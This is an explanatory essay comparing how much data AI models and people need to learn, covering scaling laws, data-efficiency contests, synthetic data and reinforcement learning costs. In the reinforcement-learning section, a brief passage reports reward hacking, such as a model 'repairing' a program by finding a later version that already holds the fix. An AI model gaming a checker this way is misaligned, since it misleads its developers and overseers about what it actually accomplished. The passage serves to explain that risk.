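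Nobody ran the program on the 20-minute version. If masking everything slowed people elevenfold in the small game too, they would need about 33,000 inputs and the gap would be around 120-fold. This is a guess, because it applies a slowdown measured in one game to a different game. The comparison also still favors people, who know that things fall and that the left arrow moves a figure left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. Prior knowledge probably accounts for a factor of ten or more here, but how much of the remaining gap it explains is unknown.

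Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, thirty people went straight to a princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored nearly four times as much.

### Did evolution supply the knowledge?

Some psychologists believe infants are born with a basic grasp of objects, agents and events. On that view, evolution did for people what pre-training does for a model, so a fair count of the data people learn from would include hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

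Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold trained parameters. It has about three billion letters of four kinds, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each. Patel allows for as much as three gigabytes. A model with five trillion parameters, his guess for the largest, takes up about ten terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 13,000 times as much as the 750 megabytes. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and the genome has to encode the rest of the body as well as the brain.

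The reply counts against the idea that people inherit a trained network, but they could still inherit a useful start, because a rule such as "things that move together are one object" takes very little space. Patel himself thinks evolution found good settings for learning, perhaps above all good loss functions, which measure the error a learner tries to reduce. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies of two months already expect objects to move as connected wholes. They begin to group things by likeness at three to five months, and can't tell a safe step from a cliff until about 18 months. The knowledge that helped most in the game is the kind that babies show earliest, and it may be partly inborn. They have to learn the rest by looking and moving around.

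If the inherited part fits into less than a gigabyte, engineers might be able to write down something like it, but its small size doesn't make it easy to find.

### Do the senses make up the difference?

Children also receive far more than words. The eyes send the brain roughly ten million bits a second. A 12-year-old who has been awake for thirteen hours a day has received visual input for about 200 million seconds, or 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, stored at 16 bits each, holds 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has had about three times as much data as the model.

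Patel allows much less for the senses, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which leaves a gap of about a thousandfold. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much text a second of sight is worth. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw bitrate meaningless, since most of what people see is predictable from what they saw a moment earlier.

People born blind or deaf provide better evidence. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about future AI, estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the data from the senses. Yet people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight. Deaf people who sign and read take in less language than hearing people, which Patel estimates at far fewer than 200 million words, and they also reach full general intelligence. So the amount of data from sight and sound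 can't explain how people learn from so little text.

This doesn't show that a child could learn from text alone. One per cent of 2 × 10¹⁵ bits is still as much as a trillion tokens, and for a blind child it includes touch, movement and people who answer questions. Frank lists that kind of conversation as another possible explanation for the gap. Gwern doubts this, because children left to choose often watch the same video hundreds of times.

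Researchers have begun to test what is special about children's data by training small models on it. *Baby Scale* (2026) used recordings of what individual children hear, and suggests that the gap between children and models has several causes, including the models' design, how they train and the data itself. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* compared training sets of 100,000 words drawn from different numbers of children. Models trained on data from more children were better at predicting children's language in general, but their grammar showed no clear trend. Transcripts leave out what children see, so experiments of this kind can't show much about the value of seeing what the words describe.

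### Learning without retraining

If prior knowledge explains much of the gap, a machine that already has plenty of it should learn quickly. Today's language models often do. They can pick up an invented notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its manual once. This is called in-context learning, because the model uses the material in its current input and its parameters don't change.

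ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability on games that none of the players have seen. The player gets a grid of coloured squares and a few permitted actions, with no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need on their first try. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

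Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% overall, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The lower-scoring harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the other also kept its earlier reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The harness clearly matters, since Zeng and colleagues got older models to 99% on the public games with software that makes them write each game's rules as a program and test it. But neither that software nor the higher-scoring harness retrains the model, so the learning still happens in context. The harness that keeps earlier reasoning is the fairer comparison with people, because they also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

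In 2018 a program needed hundreds of times as many inputs as a person to master a simple game, and in 2026 a program needed fewer. The games were different, and so were the programs' starting points. Astra had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, just as Dubey's players already had years of experience from childhood. The score counts only moves, not that earlier training or the reasoning between moves. The result is therefore good evidence that a trained model can learn a small, self-contained world from very little experience, but it provides no evidence that the model could have become that good from 200 million words.

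### What one more skill costs

Patel disputes the argument from prior knowledge. Even if the trillions of tokens are the model's equivalent of evolution and childhood, he argues, adding one more skill after that should take little extra training. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. In practice, developers pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Patel cites job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

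Models also get more practice than people do. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at one. That is perhaps 100 to several thousand times as many attempts per problem, and the model gets far more problems.

This is the best argument that the gap isn't just the result of an unfair comparison, because both learners are already educated. But it doesn't measure the minimum a model needs. Developers want a skill to be reliable across millions of users, so they may well pay for a five-hundredth expert even if the first fifty taught the model most of it. Some of the spending also goes on material missing from the model's earlier training, such as how a firm drafts its filings, which a trainee lawyer would also have to be shown.

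Developers don't leave everything to in-context learning because it works only when the input, such as a manual or a few moves of a game, contains what the model needs. What the model learns is also lost with the input unless something saves it. A craft that takes an apprentice years to learn is harder to fit into a manual. Epoch AI's board-game tests suggest that models have improved here too, but ten rounds of a board game involve much less learning than a career in tax law.

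### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

Byrnes replied under Knoche's post that he agreed it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving lessons with a car company's training data, because the teenager also has years of earlier experience. But he argued that even with the same amount of experience, the brain does something that no existing program can. Nobody can take a known general-purpose learning program, give it the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, books and videos, then thirty hours in a car, and get a human-level driver. If anyone could, he reasoned, they would have done it already, because it would be so much easier than what the car companies do.

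Knoche conceded that a few ideas are missing, especially about how to learn a world model that carries over to new situations, but he didn't expect them to be exotic. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method, trained on roughly two years of varied driving, could learn to drive as well as a person. He thought the computer in a car is too small to run such a model. Two years is far less experience than car companies use and far more than thirty hours of driving practice, but it is not obviously more than the experience a person gets in childhood.

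The two also disagreed about whether to count imagined practice. Byrnes's example was AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself 40 million times. If a later program needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could imagine the rest, an engineer short of real data would consider that a triumph. Byrnes would still count all 40 million games when comparing the program with a person, because people who play chess in their heads also spend waking hours doing it.

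Bouchard is much more pessimistic about the technology, arguing that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, that current systems lack it, and that nobody knows how to supply it. Bouchard therefore put the chance of human-level general AI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. Byrnes also thinks that a different kind of algorithm is missing, but worries that somebody may find it. Knoche at first called their conclusions nearly opposite. After Byrnes objected that they were perfectly compatible, Knoche reworded the passage to say that both think something fundamental is missing but differ over what that means for risk and timing.

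Bouchard's number also depends on the assumption that the missing method is very hard to find, which we can't infer from the size of the gap. The case also relied on AlphaStar, which had learned only from StarCraft games and so lacked the general knowledge that a trained language model brings to a new task. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is some evidence against the claim that current systems can't learn quickly, but it doesn't change Patel's point about how much it takes to add deeper skills.

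### The range

The gap runs from a million-fold to nothing, depending on what one counts:

| What one counts | People | Machines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language up to adulthood (Patel) | 200 million words | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 50,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Language, with 2023 models (Frank) | 6 to 400 million words | 0.5 to 3.6 trillion tokens | 1,250 to 600,000 |
| Language behind basic grammar (*Reading Without a Reader*) | 100 million words | 230 billion words | 2,300, with the model still behind |
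| StarCraft II at a professional level | About 1 year of play | 1,100 to 13,000 years | 1,000 to 12,000 |
| A simple game, with a blank program (Dubey and colleagues) | 3,000 to 6,500 inputs | 4 million inputs | 600 to 1,300 |
| Language and senses, in tokens (Patel) | Tens to hundreds of billions | Tens to hundreds of trillions | About 1,000 |
| Raw bits from the eyes by age 12, against text | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | None: people get three times as much |
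| Attempts at one practice problem, after education (Patel) | 1 or 2 | Hundreds to thousands | 100 to several thousand |
| Moves in an unfamiliar game, after training (ARC Prize) | Median person | Fewer on 96% of levels | None |

A company that already has a large trained model doesn't need to collect the language data in the top rows again, so its need for new data depends on the last two rows. The model may need no more practice than a person if the job resembles an unfamiliar puzzle with quick feedback, but it may need hundreds or thousands of times as much if the company has to retrain it.

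## Can larger models and ordinary improvements close the gap?

According to the best-known scaling law, a language model with unlimited parameters would need about an eighth as much text as an ordinary one to perform equally well. Better training methods have reduced the text needed by a slightly larger factor in small experiments, but by a much smaller one on larger collections of text. None of this comes close to closing a gap of a thousandfold or more.

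### What unlimited parameters would save

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team trained:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula adds up three kinds of loss:

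- E is what would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the loss due to limited data.

The constants A and B set the scale of the last two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly those terms fall. With the original value of b, 0.28, doubling the data removes about 18% of the data term.

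Because the terms add up, a larger model can make up for less data. To see how far this goes, start with a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss that its developer could get from a given amount of computing power. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. The best split is the point where shifting a little of the budget either way no longer helps, which happens when

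a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

So at that point the size term is b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) times the data term. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, which leaves room for the data term to grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss is any worse than it was. Dividing the data by k multiplies the data term by k^b, so the largest possible saving is

k = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

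The saving, k, doesn't depend on A, B or E. With the original exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, it is about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found mistakes in the original fit, and its corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, give a saving of about 7. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same law to new training runs and got rather different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, but these also give about 8.5.

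A developer who now uses 10 trillion tokens would therefore still need about 1.2 trillion. That is about 6,000 times the 200 million words that Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood.

Patel makes this argument in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, in reply to the suggestion that people learn from less data because their brains are bigger. He estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest models have perhaps 5 trillion parameters, a ratio of 20. Under the Chinchilla law, a model 20 times larger would need 4.5 times less data. A model 100 times larger would need only 6 times less, so most of the possible reduction comes from the first increases in size. For size alone to reduce the data needed a thousandfold, both exponents would have to be about 0.1, and all three fits are far from that.

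The saving depends on the starting model, though. Developers often train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that they use up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 recommended by the Chinchilla recipe. For such a model, the same reasoning gives a saving of about 200-fold, but mainly because the model used so much extra data to make up for being small. Patel's figures for the largest models are compatible with 20 tokens per parameter, so the smaller saving applies to them.

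The law is also narrower than the argument needs, because it describes a single pass over fresh text with standard training. A developer who is short of text can reuse it and change the method. The formula fits badly when text is reused. It implies that a given shortage of data raises the loss by the same amount in small and large models, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes repeatedly on limited text and found that the shortage hurt the larger ones more. The factor of 7 or 8.5 is therefore a good estimate of what increasing model size can achieve with standard training, but it doesn't show much about what other methods could achieve.

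### More passes and more models

The simplest change is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four passes work almost as well as the same amount of new text. After that, each extra pass helps less. Eventually the model starts to overfit, which means it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

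Kim and colleagues asked how much further a developer could go with unlimited computing power but a fixed amount of text. They expect this situation to become normal, citing estimates that the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. They limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual methods, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters ended up worse than one with 600 million.

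Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay is a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. A parameter keeps a large value only if the data repeatedly push it back up, which makes it harder for the model to memorise details that occur once. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual strength. With this change, larger models were always better, and the best single model did as well as the usual recipe would have done with 2.1 times as much text.

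The next gain came from ensembling. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, varying the random starting values and the order of the text, and averaged their predictions. One theory of why this works is that a passage usually contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on one kind of clue, while separately trained models happen to pick up different ones. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

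An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much data. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size, extrapolated from fitted curves.

Running five models for every word takes a lot of compute, but distillation can compress them into one. The ensemble generates a large amount of text, and a new model trains on a mixture of that and the original text. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one that was an eighth of their combined size and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Even when the generated text came from a single model, a new model of the same size could outperform it. The generated text contains no new facts about the world, so the gain must come from better use of the original 200 million tokens.

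### How a weak comparison inflates the saving

Kim and colleagues also report using 17.5 times less data when they further trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

But that copy used settings from an earlier project, while the team had tuned those for the smaller dataset. Smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the average score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, about half of the total improvement. Better settings might well have improved the 73-billion-token run too. In the abstract of the paper's later version, Kim and colleagues keep the 5.17 figure but leave out the 17.5.

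The same problem affected an entire family of models called diffusion language models, which learn to fill in blanked-out words anywhere in a passage. Earlier experiments had found them better than ordinary models at learning from repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 257-million-parameter models, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. When they applied strong weight decay to both, the diffusion model improved to 3.48 and the ordinary one to 3.42. The two are about equal, because the measurement slightly overstates the loss of diffusion models.

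Some of the benefit of hiding words remained even with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues gave ordinary models the extra task of predicting the next word with parts of the earlier text hidden, and this helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much data.

### The Slowrun record

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest, has pushed these methods further. Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the model with the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Entries in the unlimited category may use 64 high-end chips for a week.

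Entrants report their results as a data-efficiency multiple. The organisers calculate it from a reference curve, which gives the loss that nanochat, a simple public training program, reaches with different amounts of text. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full curve and reports a best loss of 2.987. Nanochat reaches 3.0026 with 1.2 billion tokens and 2.9668 with 1.4 billion, so by linear interpolation it would need about 1.287 billion to reach 2.987. That is 12.9 times the 100 million tokens entrants are allowed.

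Applying the same curve to the dated records gives this history:

| Date in 2026 | Latest change | Loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with strong weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Eight such models, averaged | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some of their layers | 3.045 | 10.1 |
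| 23 April | More models and several refinements | 3.001 | 12.1 |
| June | q0 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Q Labs originally rated its first entry at 2.4-fold. The figure in the table is higher, so Q Labs was probably using a different reference at the time. When it announced the tenfold result on 19 March, the winning ensemble had 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 for every token of training text.

q0 gets its ensemble more cheaply, because it doesn't train every model from scratch. In a single run, it starts with large adjustments to the parameters, makes them gradually smaller over two passes through the text, and saves a copy. Then it goes back to large adjustments, which move the model far enough for the next copy to make different mistakes. Each new copy also learns from the previous one's predictions. The text shows only which word came next, while the predictions also show which other words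 were plausible. Finally, the program uses a little text that it has kept aside to decide how much weight each copy should get.

The record version made 960 passes over the text and produced 480 copies. A version with 256 passes had already reached a multiple of 12.0, so nearly four times as many passes raised the multiple by less than one. One model trained normally for four passes reached a loss of 3.365, which is a multiple of 4.0 on the same curve and matches the four-pass rule of 2023. All the other passes, copies and refinements together roughly tripled that multiple.

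These multiples are sensitive to small changes in loss because the reference curve is almost flat in this region, falling by only about 0.08 between 1.0 and 1.4 billion tokens. Lowering the loss by 0.01 near the top of that range adds about 0.6 to the multiple, compared with 0.01 at the beginning of the curve. Mandal and colleagues found that repeated runs differ by only about 0.001, so chance is a minor problem. The choice of reference matters more, since lowering the reference program's loss by 0.05 throughout would reduce q0's multiple from 12.9 to 10.4.

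The gain also shows up in measures other than the loss. On three simple tests of science questions and physical common sense, q0 did as well on average as the reference program does with 16 times the text. The 16-fold figure depends on an equally flat curve, because the reference program's average score rises by less than two percentage points between 1.0 and 1.6 billion tokens.

### Making new text from old

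Besides training a model on the same documents again, a developer can use a model to write new documents based on them. Paraphrasing takes the least compute. Qin and colleagues had a small language model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as questions and answers or as a table. This helped small models more than repetition did. But the rewriting model had learned from text outside the collection, so part of the benefit may have come from that text.

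Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, mostly avoids that problem. It works in three steps:

1. Find pairs of documents in the collection that are about similar things.
2. Train a model to write the second document of each pair from the first.
3. Apply that model to the whole collection, and add what it writes to the training text.

Ordinary training teaches a model how the words within a document are related. Training on pairs of related documents also teaches it how two documents can express the same idea, such as a recipe and a restaurant review of the dish. Yang and colleagues tested the method on models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion training tokens, counting repeated and synthetic text. It produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought.

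If the scores improved in step with the data term in the Chinchilla law, 60% of the gain would correspond to about four times as much text, not twelve, because the first extra documents help more than later ones. This is still one of the more encouraging results, because the experiment was far larger than Slowrun, though finding the pairs required an outside model.

A more radical approach starts with data that contains no language. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on neural cellular automata before showing them any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding a symbol, and at every step a fixed rule updates each cell according to its neighbours. In the neural version, the rule is a small network with random parameters. To predict how the grid will change, the model has to infer the rule from earlier steps, which may help it learn to follow a text. Lee and colleagues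 reported that first training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million tokens of this data lowered its perplexity, a measure of how many words the model is effectively choosing between, by 5.7%.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested this again in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (October 2026). With the original set-up, they got a similar improvement of 5.4%. They then changed the random values that the models start with. Both versions improved, but the one trained only on text improved more, and the difference between them disappeared.

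They also tried patterns of nested brackets. Adding the artificial patterns on top of the usual training helped models with only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When both methods used the same amount of computing power, the patterns never beat text, even when training on text meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models forgot what they had learned from the patterns once they moved on to language. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

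### From millions of tokens to trillions

The artificial patterns stopped helping when the amount of text increased tenfold. If the other gains shrink in the same way, they may be of little use to leading developers, who use at least 100,000 times as much text as a Slowrun entrant.

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the best method cut the data needed by about a factor of five each time. The fitted curves for the old and new methods fall at nearly the same rate towards nearly the same limit. If that continues, the saving will stay constant however much text there is, which would make the method a purely incremental improvement. But 1.6 billion tokens is 6,000 times less than 10 trillion, and the team describes its curves as noisy.

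Qin and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion about repetition and paraphrasing. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion different tokens, and measured how much each repeated token was worth compared with a new one. Their law replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

D + η × D′

Here D′ is the number of repeated tokens, and η is their value, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as new). As a developer adds more passes, η falls and the effective total levels off at D × (1 + R). The ceiling R depends on the size of the model and on how much text it has per parameter:

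R = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

For repetition, both ρ and σ are about −0.4. A larger model therefore gets less out of extra passes, and so does one that already has plenty of text. With the published values and 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited repetition would be worth this much:

| Parameters | Different tokens | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 9.3 times |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 5.0 times |
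| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.5 times |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 times |
| 5 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.1 times |

Only the first two rows fall within the range of model sizes Qin and colleagues tested. To check how well their law extrapolates, they fitted it to their two smallest sizes and predicted the others, which were up to 20 times larger. The typical error rose from about 5% of the loss to about 8%. For a loss of 3, an 8% error is 0.24, which is far larger than the differences between most of the Slowrun records. The last row extends the law to a model more than 8,000 times larger than any in the study, so the trend in the table is more reliable than the final number.

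The formula also shows that Slowrun's conditions favour repeating data. A model with 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens has 18 parameters per token, whereas a compute-optimal model has about 20 tokens per parameter. Under Slowrun's conditions, the formula would allow repetition to be worth up to 31 times the data, well above the multiple of 12.9. The limit would be much lower for a developer with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens.

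The two studies do not quite contradict each other. Kim and colleagues let the size and number of models grow without limit for each amount of text, while Qin and colleagues held the size fixed and did not test ensembles. Ensembles might still help at a scale where repetition no longer does. Q Labs itself says it is an open question how its winning techniques scale.

Even if the gains held, computing power would be an obstacle. Matching q0's 960 passes on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take nearly a thousand times the computing power of a single pass. If the computing power for pre-training keeps growing fourfold a year, it will take about five years to grow that much.

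Results from larger experiments are more modest. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a network that processes text through the same layers more than once and can use its earlier intermediate results. It needed 1.7 times fewer tokens to match the loss that a standard model with 700 million parameters reached after 400 billion tokens, which is 4,000 times as much text as Slowrun allows. This is a useful improvement, though it comes from one design change, whereas q0 combines many.

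Other improvements make training faster but less data-efficient. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a way to train two to three times faster by having the model process several tokens at once for part of the training. The faster run used 2 trillion tokens, compared with 1.05 trillion for the ordinary one. The method is useful for developers who have text to spare.

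### How long would compounding take?

If data efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a gap of size G takes log G / log g years to close:

| Gain per year | Thousandfold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 26 years | 53 years |
| 1.7 times | 13 years | 26 years |
| 2 times | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 6 years |

The first two rows assume one improvement as good as Xu's or Zhu's every year. At a tenfold yearly gain, a thousandfold gap would close in three years, which is less time than many drug trials take. So whether incremental improvement is enough depends heavily on its pace.

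The calculation assumes that each gain multiplies the ones before it, which is often wrong. Strong weight decay and diffusion training both prevent overfitting, and a model that already used strong weight decay gained little from diffusion training. When Kim and colleagues continued training Llama on mathematics, weight decay did not help. The savings from larger models and from q0 also overlap, since q0's models are already very large for the amount of text they are trained on. Even if these two savings multiplied fully, 8.5 times 12.9 is about 110, which would still leave a factor of about nine in a thousandfold gap and about 9,000 in a millionfold one.

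No measured trend here supports either doubling or a tenfold gain every year. Slowrun comes closest, but its record covers only about four months. The multiple grew 2.6-fold in the first three weeks, 1.2-fold in the next five, and by about 6% between late April and q0 in June. New contests often start with fast gains because entrants first bring in known methods, such as ensembling. Projecting the first three weeks over a year would give an implausibly high rate, and the slower period since then is too short to give a reliable one.

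Longer records track cost and training time. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, calculated in January 2026 that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 had fallen from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a rate he put at about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some of that fall came from cheaper and faster chips, so it doesn't measure data efficiency. A LessWrong post, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, charts the training tokens, computation and time that successive speedrun winners used, and finds that nearly all the gains came from doing less computation. Using fewer tokens is one way to reduce computation, and Q Labs agrees that speedruns have produced real gains in data efficiency. But speedruns are judged on time, which rules out methods that learn more from each token by working on it for longer.

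A company that wants to add one skill to a trained model may face a gap of only a hundredfold. If data efficiency doubled every year, that gap would close in less than seven years, and a gain as large as q0's would immediately cut it to about eightfold. But the gain would have to carry over from web text to the new skill's data, and to a model that has already learned from trillions of tokens. The two experiments that continued training an existing model got very different results. Kim and colleagues got their 17.5-fold saving on mathematics in comparison with a run whose settings were untuned. Zhu and colleagues got a 1.4-fold saving in comparison with a matched run on 100 billion tokens.

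## How far can AI advance without learning more efficiently?

Developers can tolerate an AI system that needs hundreds of times as much practice as a person if the practice is cheap and enough customers share the cost. By late 2026, AI systems trained largely through this kind of extensive practice had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics and produced acceptable work on about two in five freelance projects in a standard test. The approach is harder to use where no program can check the results or where few people need the skill.

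### How attempts become training data

With a verifiable reward, a developer can train a model on problems for which nobody has written out a solution. All it takes is the problem and a program that can check the answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, as a prominent method. One round of it works roughly like this:

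1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, say 64. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

   advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in the other attempts less likely.
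5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose two of the 64 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174, so each success gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18. The two successes together count for as much as the 62 failures. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

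The method wastes a lot of experience. An attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the checker returns only a single bit, right or wrong. A student who gets a sum wrong can look for the faulty step, whereas the basic version of the method makes every token of a failed attempt less likely, including those in the correct steps.

### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training tasks for them. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. One suggested replacing a task with a harder one once the model solves it about 70% of the time. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) similarly cites a controlled experiment in which training worked best on problems that were neither easy nor impossible for the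 model.

A low starting success rate quickly makes practice unaffordable. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected an attempt at a typical practice task to take about half a million tokens by 2026. At the price they used, $15 per million tokens, an attempt costs $7.50:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 | Average cost of one success |
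|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | $75 |
| 1 in 50 | 73% | $375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | $7,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | $7.5 million |

If copying expert demonstrations first raises the model's chance of success from one in a million to one in fifty, each success takes, on average, 20,000 times fewer attempts.

Rewarding a model's occasional correct answers may reinforce bad reasoning, because bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training strengthens the correct method if the model picks it often enough at first. Otherwise, training can strengthen a wrong method that earns the reward half the time.

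The checker can be wrong too. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program may find a later version of the code that already contains the repair. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training against a faulty checker raises the reward but lowers the share of correct answers. They also prove that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect the problem. Even automated practice therefore needs a person or a second, better checker to audit a sample of the answers.

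### Sharing the cost

Erdil and colleagues estimate that the computing for 64 attempts at one task costs $480. They assume that a developer reuses each task in five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. They had a reason to favour a high figure, because they sell practice tasks to AI companies and used the estimate to argue that companies should pay more for each one. Barber and Denain heard prices for building a task that were mostly between $200 and $2,000.

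Suppose a developer wants a model to prepare the monthly accounts of small firms. It orders 10,000 practice tasks at $1,000 each and spends $2,400 on computing power per task, for a total of $34 million. If the model makes 3.2 million attempts, a person who took an hour on each would need 1,600 years of full-time work to make as many.

An accountant who prepared ten sets of accounts every working day for 40 years would complete 100,000. If learning the skill had cost $34 million, that would add $340 to the price of each set. A model can do the same job for every firm that wants it:

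| Times the skill is used | Training cost per use | If learning took a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $3,400 | $340 |
| 100,000 (one long career) | $340 | $34 |
| 10 million | $3.40 | $0.34 |
| 1 billion | $0.03 | $0.003 |

If a skill is used a billion times, a tenfold improvement in data efficiency saves the customer three cents. The saving is large only for skills that are used less often. By contrast, nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer, an example from Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay.

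Copying complicates the argument a little. Patel notes that freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months, and suspects this is because rivals can train on the commercial models' answers. Such copying spreads the cost of practice over even more users, but the company that paid for the practice isn't paid by all of them.

### Mathematics at machine speed

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. Attempts need no laboratory, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however long or strange the proof is.

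In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that a smooth flow can do so when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started work, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

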